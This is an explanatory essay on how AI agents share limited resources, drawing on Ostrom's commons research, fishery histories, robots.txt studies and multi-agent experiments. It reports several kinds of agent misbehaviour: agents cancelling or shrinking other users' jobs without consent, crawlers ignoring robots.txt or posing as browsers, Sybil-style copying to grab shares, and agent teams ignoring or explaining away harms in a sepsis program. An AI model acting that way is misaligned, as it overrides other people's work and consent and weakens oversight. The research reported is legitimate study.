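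The scheduler let agents cancel other users' jobs. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a run. The Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and the Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The group had no rule about who could cut whose jobs, so an agent could either interfere without consent or do nothing while the budget ran down.

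The agents in the clinic were also reluctant to act. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5's teams handled 70% of cases successfully, compared with 85% for a coordinator. For 80% of the patients they failed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but the agents tended to book these patients for a later day rather than move somebody's routine appointment. Opus 5's teams did better without a message channel (81% against 70% in comparable runs), probably because the agents could still read each other's notes on patients. Talking had helped the agents in GovSim, but they had no shared notes to read.

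A milder version of the same failure occurred in the code repository, where the test servers could not check every fix before the release. The two Claude models' teams delivered 81% and 78% of the best plan's value, while coordinators delivered 92% and 93%. The teams mostly merged fixes in an order that had little to do with how important each fix was.

The personal assistants, by contrast, acted too soon. In each scenario, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of the runs it ordered before the request had reached its working context. Coordinators honoured these requests about twice as often as teams.

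Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting:

- **A lead for the token budget.** They added an agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others. Every version of this beat the leaderless team, by 13 to 57 percentage points. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, though not of sixteen. The comparison favours the lead somewhat, because its instructions said to put tokens where they did most good, whereas the coordinator heard only that it should do its best for everyone.
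- **Clearer instructions at the clinic.** Agents had to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from any caller, and finish the booking before the call ended. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, well above their coordinators.
- **A forced reading of messages for the assistants.** The ordering system refused to place an order until the agent had read its messages. In reruns of failed attempts, this rescued 73% for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% when the researchers simply tried again. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.
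- **A priority list for the repository.** The agents learned the release manager's order of priority, and a lead told them at the start which fix to drop. Teams then reached 97% of the best plan, though the researchers ran this version only five times per scenario.

None of these remedies worked everywhere. Having a lead rescued the token budget but did nothing for the dinner orders. More importantly for self-government, the researchers imposed each remedy by changing the agents' instructions, roles or software. Nobody has that power over a public repository where hundreds of strangers' agents meet, and Paliskara and colleagues accept that shared workspaces may have neither a lead nor common guidance. Their results show that agents can follow a good rule once they have one, but the agents did not come up with these rules themselves.

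### Everyone acts alike

Agents that act promptly can still fail if they all do the same thing. In correlated behaviour, many agents make the same choice at once because they share a model or a prompt. Anthropic found this repeatedly among copies of its own models. When 30 agents started building a computer game together, 18 gave their separate branches of the code the same name. Agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on subject, repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated game in which players gain by cooperating, the agents all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment.

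These coincidences are harmless when each agent works alone, but they cause problems when agents share a resource with limited capacity. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with finite bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. Such a program helps an agent only while the others aren't running one too. In one run the agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

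Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different tasks and histories and run on different companies' models. But some variety may not be enough if they all receive the same message. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with a commuting game. Every day, fifty agents running GPT-5.4-mini choose between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone uses it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent has its own record of past journeys, and some care more about time than others.

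When the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and might crowd that road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents stayed on the busy road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 by switching alone, but they rarely did, even after 100 rounds.

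The warning's effect depends heavily on the model. It added only three to five minutes for groups running Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini also did better with reasoning on, averaging 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But reasoning doesn't reliably prevent jams. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, jammed one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning.

People coped much better. Six groups of 20 people received the tip and the warning and averaged 62 minutes. Some of them habitually took the recommended road, others habitually avoided it, and these habits roughly cancelled out. Giving agents different messages produced a little of the same variety. Groups of 20 agents averaged 65 minutes when five got the warning and the rest got only travel times, 71 when nobody got the warning, and 95 when everyone did. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people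 learned to use the road that the agents avoided. They averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so anyone who had sent an agent would have been worse off.

The same research group's server experiments show that correlated behaviour can also leave capacity idle. In one test, Ezaki and colleagues showed nine waiting agents a record proving that a broken server was working again. That server had room for six jobs and the other had room for two, so the group could have finished eight. With four of the five models, almost every agent chose the recovered server, so the group finished about six jobs and left the other server empty. With the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, too many agents chose the smaller server, and the group finished fewer than five jobs on average. Every agent had correct information, and most used it sensibly. Telling two of the models that nine agents were competing did not solve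 the problem.

### Why a private difference breaks the tie

Suppose two agents face two servers with room for one job each. They run the same model, see the same prompt and cannot talk, so each picks the first server with the same probability, p. They end up on different servers with this probability:

chance of a split = 2 × p × (1 − p)

If two copies of a model choose between two servers and the model always picks the first, they always collide. The best they can do is choose at random with equal probability, and even then they collide half the time. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *Theory of Scene*. With four identical agents and four servers, the chance that each gets its own server is never above 10%. A more intelligent model doesn't raise the limit, because every copy still chooses with the same probabilities.

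The limit no longer applies if each agent has a different private value. For example, if one agent has the number 1 and the other has the number 2, the same model can send the first agent to one server and the second to the other every time. The numbers only have to differ and lead the agents to different choices, so they don't need to carry any information about the servers.

This is why the unexplained numbers mentioned earlier helped two of the models. Ezaki and colleagues gave these numbers to the nine agents at the recovered server. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one, but both kinds of group used the same set of 24 random numbers.

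| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Across all the groups, these two models chose each server at about the same rate whether agents in a group had the same number or different numbers. But the choices were distributed differently within each group. In a related test, Sol's agents never chose the small server when their number was below 0.7 but usually did when it was higher. As a result, a few agents from each group chose the small server when their numbers differed, but whole groups moved together when they shared a number, and some then overcrowded the small server, which had room for only two.

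Giving each agent a random number helps only if the model responds to it. Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every agent to the recovered server, and GPT-6 Luna's choices barely changed. Haiku's agents did spread out when the researchers added a rule assigning those with low numbers to the small server and the rest to the large one. The group then finished about 7.5 jobs. It fell short of eight because the random numbers put too many agents on the small server in some groups and too few in others.

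Yuan and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with names. In their game, two agents collect coloured balls, and if both reach for the same ball, neither gets it. They called one agent Leader and the other Follower, but the names alone did not help. With randomness switched off, the pair never completed the task, because the names didn't specify which balls each agent should take. Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice worked better but was unreliable. When the two needed to choose differently, the prediction was right only about 30% of the time. The agents did best when told to work out a division of the whole task from what both could see, then take the part that matched their role. Across the researchers' games, this raised success from 71% with prediction to almost 100%. In a version of GovSim where agents couldn't talk, the same method raised the total catch from 207 to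 400.

These are stylised games with a known number of players, and a number or a role only settles who goes where, without reducing the group's total demand. The four researchers with too many jobs for their token budget would still need a rule about whose work to drop. Numbers also have to be assigned somehow, and they work only if each agent holds exactly one. An operator that enters ten copies of an agent gets ten numbers, and so ten places in the queue.

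## What happens when outsiders get in or members cannot be counted?

A group that shares turns fairly can still fail if it cannot limit the number of turns, as happened in Mawelle, a fishing village at the southern tip of Sri Lanka. In a boundary failure like this, a group loses control over who may use the resource, or over what counts as one member. AI agents are exposed to both problems because an operator can easily turn one agent into many.

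### How Mawelle lost its beach

Ostrom takes the story from Paul Alexander, who spent two years in the village. About 300 fishers lived there, and most used beach seines, half-mile-long nets that could land a ton of fish at once. A net cost about three times an average household's yearly income. Hauling one in took at least eight men, so each net had eight shares, and the owners did the work and split the catch. The beach had room for only two nets at a time.

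Of the two launching sites, the harbour side produced the biggest catches, while the rock side was steadier when fish were few. The first haul of the morning was usually the largest and fetched the best price. The fishers put all the nets in a fixed order. Each net moved up the order until it had the dawn haul on the harbour side, and its next turn was the dawn haul on the rock side. Alexander never saw a dispute about this order, although three men were murdered in the village during his stay.

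The rota had developed when there were about 20 nets, or 160 shares. A man with one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If his two sons divided that share, each received 1/320. But if one son helped build a new net, the total rose to 168 shares and each son received 1/168, nearly twice as much. Everyone else's share shrank by about 5%. The village grew by 70% between 1901 and 1931, so many families faced this choice.

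In 1933 the government limited each beach along the coast to the nets already in use, 32 at Mawelle, but it did not enforce the limit. A new road and an ice factory then opened up the market for fresh fish, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. After several petitions from the fishers, a government agent agreed in 1946 to cap the number at 77. Only seven more nets appeared over the next two decades.

Party politics ended that restraint. In 1964 an entrepreneur named David Mahattea asked the local member of parliament for permission to build new nets. A district official at first refused, saying there were already too many, but later relented. Another faction leader backed the opposition's candidate, who won the next election, and that faction also got new nets. The two factions added 24 nets to the existing 84.

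The other fishers tried to use the rota to keep the new nets out. Net 85 could go out only after net 84, and one family owned shares in both net 84 and net 1. When net 84's turn came, the family launched net 1 instead, which restarted the cycle without the new nets. This worked twice. In 1966 the crews of nets 1 and 85 launched at the same time and fought at sea. Armed police, whom Mahattea had warned in advance, prevented a riot, then stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns.

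The rota still divided access fairly, but among far too many nets. By 1971 the average net went out only seven times a year. An owner with a single share made a profit about one year in three, when his net's turn fell in the best season.

Schlager (1990), in *Model Specification and Policy Analysis*, gives the standard economic explanation. People keep joining an open fishery as long as they can cover their costs, so entry stops only when the fishery as a whole makes no profit. Suppose a beach yields fish worth 100 a year and each net costs 1 a year. Twenty nets make a total profit of 80, sixty make 40, and a hundred make nothing, though no owner loses money.

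According to Ostrom, the fishers knew what extra nets would do, and most of them wanted a limit. She doesn't think they were bad at making rules, but they had no authority to enforce a limit, and anyone with the right political friends could get round it. AI agents could probably run a rota as good as Mawelle's, but they would still need some way to refuse a newcomer.

### Roving bandits

Mawelle's decline took decades, but Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006) warn in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* that exploitation can also empty a stock before regulators can respond. The economist Mancur Olson coined the term "roving bandits". In fisheries, it refers to distant harvesters and markets that have no local ties and so no reason to conserve, according to the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries*.

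Maine's sea urchin fishery is the best-documented example. Japan's own urchin stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, and its importers turned to increasingly distant coasts. Johnson, Wilson and colleagues report in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons* that harvesters landed 1.4 million pounds in 1987, when that demand reached Maine, and about 42 million in 1993. The state first required a special permit in 1992 and stopped issuing new licences in 1994, when nearly 3,000 people already had one. It set up an advisory council of fishers and scientists in 1996. By 2009 the catch had fallen back to 1.45 million pounds.

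The rules came too late, and they also set boundaries at the wrong scale. Urchins live on rocky ledges and recover ledge by ledge, over distances of tens to a few hundred metres. A licence covered a far larger area, so a diver who spared the urchins on one ledge left them for the next diver. Johnson and colleagues conclude that each ledge was still under open access, although the state had closed the fishery to newcomers. They based their account of how divers worked on interviews with a handful of leading fishers, a buyer and two scientists.

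An operator whose agents can leave one public database for another has the same incentives as the urchin buyers but moves much faster. A group that starts writing its rules when the newcomers arrive therefore has even less time than Maine had.

### One operator, eleven members

The fishers of Mawelle could count their nets, but AI agents are harder to count because an operator can start another copy of one for the cost of the computing it uses. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur called this problem the Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He showed that one party can almost always pass itself off as many unless a central authority vouches for identities.

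Suppose ten members, each with a different operator, divide a resource equally. One operator then adds ten copies of its agent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 | 20 |
| Share of the operator with the copies | 1/10 | 11/20 |
| Share of each of the other nine | 1/10 | 1/20 |

With *k* copies, the operator's share is:

share = (1 + k) / (10 + k)

The operator now gets more than half of the resource, even though none of its agents has taken more than the rule allows. It also has a majority in any vote, which it could have had with only nine copies.

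The damage is worse if the rule gives each member a fixed amount. In the harvest model described earlier, a lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 a round forever, so ten members can take five each. If twenty members take five each, they empty the lake in one round.

The other operators can respond by adding copies too. Suppose each agent costs its operator 1% of the resource per round to run. If every operator starts with one agent, adding a second raises an operator's share from 10% to 18% for an extra cost of only 1%. Each operator has a reason to keep adding agents until all of them have nine. Each then receives a tenth of the resource, as at the start, but spends nine-tenths of that on running its agents. Cheaper copies would not help, because at a tenth of the cost each operator would run about ninety agents and waste about as much. The same thing happened at Mawelle, where families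 built nets to protect their share, and everyone ended up with more nets and less profit.

A group could guard against expelled agents that return under new names by giving every newcomer very little at first, but this would also disadvantage honest newcomers.

### A greedy outsider in the lake

*Restitution Over Deterrence* reports an experiment that added a single greedy outsider to a standard fishing simulation, in which language-model agents often cooperate if left alone. The fish were gone within two to three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents.

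The researchers then gave the group the formal power to sanction an agent by majority vote, which immediately returned that agent's catch to the lake. Results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider and returning the catch after a delay both worked less well.

The harvest model suggests why. In the earlier example, one member took 40 from a full lake and four others took ten each, which left 20. The next round depends on what the group does about the 40:

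| Response | Stock at the start of the next round |
|---|---|
| Return the 40 before the fish breed | 100 |
| Return the 40 after the fish breed | 80 |
| Expel the offender and return nothing | 40 |

The researchers used only eight repetitions, each with a different random starting point. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.015), but eight repetitions of one simulated fishery are weak evidence of how large it would be elsewhere. Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone, so the need for a formal penalty may vary with the model.

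The remedy also relies on conditions that a real group might not have. The simulation carried out the vote automatically. The stolen fish could go back into the lake, but nobody can return tokens that an agent has already used. A majority vote also requires a group that can count its members. In the example above, the operator that runs eleven of the twenty agents could block any sanction against itself and vote to confiscate the honest members' catch.

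### Robots.txt, a boundary that visitors can ignore

Since 1994, websites have had a boundary rule for crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically. A site's owner can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages crawlers may open and how long they should wait between requests. Each crawler identifies itself by a name its operator chooses. The file cannot stop a crawler, and *terms.txt* (2026) describes it as a statement of preference that people are trying to use as a licensing system.

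Crawlers can overload the server behind a web page, even though reading the page does not use it up. This happened at the small code-hosting sites mentioned earlier. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that bots made 57.5% of all requests for web pages by June 2026. Site owners had put up with crawlers because search engines sent them visitors in return. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare's figures for mid-2025, when Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent. OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 pages per visitor, and Anthropic's fetched 73,000.

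Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, measured how well crawlers obey robots.txt files. They published a series of increasingly strict files on one busy university website, each for two weeks. The first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, the second limited most of them to one section of the site, and the third banned most of them altogether. The table shows how much of each crawler's activity followed the rule.

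| Crawler | 30-second wait | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Average across types of bot | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Even the figures for the 30-second wait overstate compliance, because many bots already left that much time between requests. Under the full ban, 15 of 47 bots never opened the file containing the rules. Impostors may have produced some of the worst results, since the strict versions of the rules exempted eight bots, mostly well-known search crawlers, and any program can use a false name.

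Later figures come mostly from TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI bots and so has an interest in the subject. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter it was 30%, according to Digiday. Some of this increase may come from site owners adding more bans, which would make previously allowed requests count as bypasses.

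Some operators have also openly stopped treating robots.txt as binding. ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, obeyed the full ban in early 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the wording that had committed it to robots.txt (PPC Land, 2026). It now says that because a user initiates these visits, the rules "may not apply". Google and Perplexity take a similar view of their own user-triggered fetchers, while Anthropic says its bots respect the file. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned it by name.

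The disagreement is partly about whether the visitor is the person who asked the question, as OpenAI holds, or the program, as the site owner holds. Courts haven't settled the matter. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a retailer's case against a shopping agent that worked inside customers' accounts without announcing itself as an AI. The retailer won a preliminary injunction, but a US appeals court overturned it in August 2026.

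Other crawlers hide their identity. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, set up 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler different made-up facts. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites, and the made-up facts in the answers showed which crawlers had supplied each chatbot. The companies had not disclosed several of these crawlers. Many chatbots' crawlers posed as ordinary browsers. Some rotated through many names, so a site owner who sees only the names can't tell one repeat visitor from many different ones.

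Operators who obey the rule also lose access to much of the better material, while rivals who ignore it keep that access. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. Crawler operators also have much less reason to believe that their rivals are complying than Ostrom's farmers had, since the farmers could see what their neighbours did.

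### What site owners did next

Many owners stopped relying on requests. TollBit found that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose 336% in the year to mid-2025. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which filters traffic for its customers' websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced that in September 2026 Cloudflare would start blocking both crawlers that collect training data and agents acting for a user, by default, on new customers' pages with advertisements. It would also withdraw trusted status from bots that misuse what they collect. Lee and Becker expect this to be a strong deterrent, because more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare.

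According to PPC Land, a study by Rutgers and Wharton researchers found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Seiden and colleagues found that chatbots could still repeat a blocked site's content if a search engine had already indexed it.

Robots.txt is an imperfect test of self-government because site owners write the rules and crawler operators have no say in them. Agents might respect a boundary more if they had helped to draw it. But robots.txt still shows what can happen when crawlers can ignore a boundary without consequence. Compliance was patchy, and site owners who wanted enforcement turned to a company that could block crawlers.

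### Where agents could keep a boundary

AI agents are most at risk of boundary failure where strangers can join, as in public code repositories and databases. The risk is much smaller inside one firm. The four researchers who shared a token budget had one agent each, and their employer could tell which agent was whose. A fifth agent would need the firm's permission. That boundary holds because someone outside the group controls admission. Mawelle's fishers asked for the same kind of help and eventually lost it.

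Requiring strangers to post a deposit, which they forfeit if they break the rules, would make it expensive to cheat and return under a new name. It would do much less to stop an operator from running many copies that follow every rule, because the operator would get all the deposits back. A group can remove the advantage of running copies by giving each operator one share, however many agents they run, but then someone has to establish who the operators are.

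## What happens when monitoring breaks down?

Even a group that knows who its members are has to find out how much of the shared resource each one takes. Ostrom's farmers followed their rules as long as most of their neighbours did, and a member who can't see what the others take can't tell whether they are still following the rules. Monitoring lets members check, but somebody has to do it, and everyone benefits whether or not they helped.

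### Why members leave the checking to others

Suppose ten members share a resource. A check uses up 1 unit of the checker's own resources and, by stopping a breach, saves the group 5. The group gains 4 overall, but the checker gets only a tenth of the saving, 0.5, and ends up 0.5 worse off. The other nine gain 0.5 each for doing nothing. If all ten reason this way, nobody checks. This is second-order free-riding, in which members leave monitoring and sanctioning to others. It gets worse as the group grows, because in a group of 100 the checker's share of the saving is only 0.05.

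Even a member who sees a breach may keep quiet. According to *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a witness risks the offender's anger without knowing whether a report will lead to any punishment. Other members may falsely accuse their rivals and protect their friends.

Some groups avoid the problem because monitoring takes almost no extra effort, as when the next farmer in line is already standing by the canal. This works less well on large irrigation systems, which more often have guards. The FAO cites a study in the Philippines that found no formal guards on 80% of systems under 50 hectares, 55% of those between 50 and 100 hectares, and 30% of those above 100.

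Guards seem to help ensure that people follow shared rules. In a survey of irrigation systems, mostly in Asia, farmers routinely followed the rules in 13 of the 14 farmer-owned systems with guards, but in only five of the 11 without them. They also did so in seven of the 11 government-owned systems with guards, where the guards were less likely to punish anyone. The survey did not control for the size of the systems. Those without guards were probably smaller and easier to watch, so the comparison may understate how much guards help.

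A guard also needs a reason to do the job well. Japanese villages sent young men out on horseback every day to look for intruders on the common land, and the job was one of the most prestigious a young man could have. In some villages every eligible man took a turn, so no family lost a worker for long. At Törbel, the official kept half of each fine.

Paying guards has its own weakness. Breen and Tavoni's *Guards vs Vigilantes* compares a model community whose members punish over-users themselves with one that pays guards through a tax. Guards can prevent all overuse under a wider range of conditions, but the community with guards can also get stuck with everyone overusing the resource and paying a penalty that is too small to deter anyone.

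### The inspection game

Game theorists use a simple model, the inspection game, to work out how much cheating to expect when monitors also look after their own interests. A member can cheat or obey, and a monitor can check or not. Cheating brings the member a gain, g. If the monitor catches the member, the member pays a penalty, F. When the monitor checks with probability p, cheating pays if

g > p × F

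Each check costs the monitor c, and each catch earns the monitor a reward, b. When members cheat at a rate q, checking pays if

q × b > c

Neither side can settle on always doing the same thing. If the monitor always checked, nobody would cheat, and the monitor would be paying for checks that found nothing. If the monitor never checked, everyone would cheat. As Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) explain in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, the only equilibrium is the point at which neither side can gain by changing:

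q = c / b

p = g / F

This holds as long as the penalty exceeds the gain and the reward exceeds the cost of a check. The cheating rate depends only on the monitor's cost and reward, and the penalty affects only how often the monitor checks. In this example the gain from cheating is 2.

| Situation | Cost of a check (c) | Reward for a catch (b) | Penalty (F) | Cheating rate (q) | Checking rate (p) |
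|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| The penalty doubles | 1 | 5 | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| Checks become cheaper | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 2% | 20% |
| The penalty doubles and the monitor keeps half | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 10% |

A higher penalty deters cheating at first, but the monitor then finds fewer cheats and checks less often, until cheating is back at 20%. With cheaper checks, cheating stays lower, because the checks are worth making even when few members cheat. The last row shows the advantage of Törbel's arrangement, in which the monitor keeps half of every fine. A higher fine then also raises the monitor's reward for catching a cheat, and cheating falls.

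People are often less calculating than this, which may be why harsher penalties do sometimes deter them. Ishikawa and Fontanari also studied members and monitors who copy whoever did better. In very large groups, cheating and checking rise and fall in endless cycles. In smaller groups, chance eventually ends the cycle, leaving either everyone or nobody cheating. Universal cheating is most likely when penalties are moderate, and less likely when they are high or only slightly larger than the gain from cheating.

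The model's most worrying result is that when a group has very few monitors, the penalty stops mattering and the outcome depends on how common cheating is at the start. Cheating dies out if it starts above c/b, but spreads to everyone if it starts below. This is likely because checking isn't worthwhile while cheats are rare, so the few monitors all give up before cheating spreads enough to change that. The model then has no monitors left for others to copy.

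Real monitors can start again after they have stopped, so the model exaggerates the danger. But monitors in a well-behaved group could still stop because they never catch anyone. Ostrom's farmers were less exposed to this risk because they watched partly for reassurance.

### Evidence from forests and villages

Gibson, Williams and Ostrom tested whether enforcement matters more than other factors thought to make a commons succeed. They used data on 178 groups of forest users from a research programme that followed the same methods in more than ten countries. For each group, they recorded how regularly it monitored its members and punished breaches, and how its members thought the forest's condition had changed. They then compared groups that were alike in one other respect. The table shows how many groups rated their forest well.

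| Groups compared | Sporadic enforcement | Frequent enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Little cooperation in forest work | 19 of 60 (32%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| Much cooperation in forest work | 6 of 28 (21%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| No formal organisation | 11 of 67 (16%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Formal organisation | 14 of 25 (56%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |
| Low dependence on the forest | 7 of 24 (29%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |
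| High dependence on the forest | 17 of 61 (28%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |

Groups that often enforced their rules did better in every row, although chance could explain the difference among formally organised groups. Only about a fifth of the groups that worked together a lot but rarely enforced their rules rated their forest well, so other kinds of cooperation did not substitute for enforcement.

These figures can't show that enforcement saved the forests. Researchers had visited few of the sites more than once, so they couldn't rule out that healthy forests gave people a reason to guard them. The users also judged their own forests, and the measure combines monitoring with punishment. When Gibson and colleagues put all four factors into one statistical model, only 71 groups had enough data, and the effect of enforcement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). *Forest commons and local enforcement*,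 a later analysis from the same programme, covers nine countries and controls for more of the alternative explanations, including group size and the forest's commercial value. It still links stronger local enforcement to a better chance that the forest will regrow.

If monitors lose more than they gain by monitoring, it is unclear why anyone does it. Rustagi (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied this question in 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia. The researchers used an experiment to measure conditional cooperation, which means contributing when others do, and a survey to measure the monitoring that members did at their own expense. Both helped to explain which groups managed their forest well. Some people, then, will watch over a commons even though a purely selfish member would leave it to others. But cooperative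 values may not be enough without rules. *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* reports that forests were in the best condition where groups had both formal rules and cooperative values, and that neither worked as well alone.

All these groups had chosen for themselves whether to monitor. The best evidence on the effect of monitoring itself comes from randomised trials, which Slough, Rubenson and colleagues describe in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. The trials covered 747 communities in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda that shared forests, groundwater or surface water. The researchers introduced monitoring in 400 of them, chosen at random, and compared these with the other 347. Trained, paid local monitors inspected the resource for at least a year and reported their findings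 to their neighbours and usually to whoever managed the resource.

Monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and left people better informed about it and more satisfied with it. Purohit notes in a brief on the trials that the effects were largest where overuse was worst. But monitoring did not consistently make people more willing to protect the resource, as willingness rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. The trials supplied information rather than penalties, which may be one reason the effects were small.

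In five of the six countries, at least 80% of the communities kept up their monitoring in every quarter of the year. The monitors were paid, so this doesn't show that they would have continued without pay. The exception was Brazil, where the local partners were less present and some communities couldn't use the measuring devices. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* also reports that communities were less likely to take up monitoring when their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. The groups that most need help organising may therefore be the least able to use a monitoring scheme they are given.

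### Cheap checks for AI agents

AI agents start with a large advantage in monitoring, because software already records much of what they do. The scheduler that hands out a shared token budget has to track how many tokens each job uses, and a program can check every record against the rule with almost no effort. In the inspection game, cutting the effort of a check from 1 to 0.1 reduces cheating from 20% to 2%.

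Automatic checks could work even better. A program that inspects every withdrawal keeps checking when cheating is rare, because it runs each check whether or not it seems worth the effort. Penalties then work as most people expect, and if the program catches every breach, any penalty larger than the gain makes cheating unprofitable.

Reading a log is only part of the work of monitoring. A log may show that one agent took 90 million tokens overnight, but not whether the job was as urgent as the agent said, or whether two agents with different names belong to the same operator. Someone has to investigate such questions and act on the findings. This takes time and computing power, and members can still leave it to others.

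In the earlier example, a monitor who gets only a tenth of the group's saving of 5 has a private reward of 0.5. If a check costs 0.1, the equilibrium cheating rate is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The rate would be the same if a check cost 1 and the monitor kept the whole saving. Easy checks also depend on accurate records, because an agent that can alter the log can hide what it took.

### Teams in which nobody checks

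Some evidence suggests that AI agents neglect checking even when they have no selfish reason to. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight coders. They tested five Anthropic models, running each version about 30 times. All nine members of a team used the same model and worked towards the same goals.

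In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but missing a case of sepsis is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if everyone else was discharged. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

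Teams of agents made worse choices than single agents. When Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, worked in a team, the finished program's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task did not reliably predict how a team of its copies would do on another.

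To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed the harm, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's sepsis teams did each of these less often than single agents. Agents who noticed a problem outside their own part of the code sometimes ignored it, explained it away, or left it to someone else. This pattern, which researchers call diffusion of responsibility, resembles the inactivity in the larger token-budget teams described earlier.

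The researchers also tried to repair the teams. The table's first column of figures shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, across all five models. The second shows how much of that advantage remains after adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Advantage over an ordinary team | Advantage after adjustment |
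|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 12 points |

Most of the single agent's advantage over the teams disappears after the adjustment, so the missing checks probably account for much of the teams' failure. Making one of the eight coders a safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, restored the checking. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made each coder more cautious but did not lead to more checking. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. The group chat's advantage could be due to chance.

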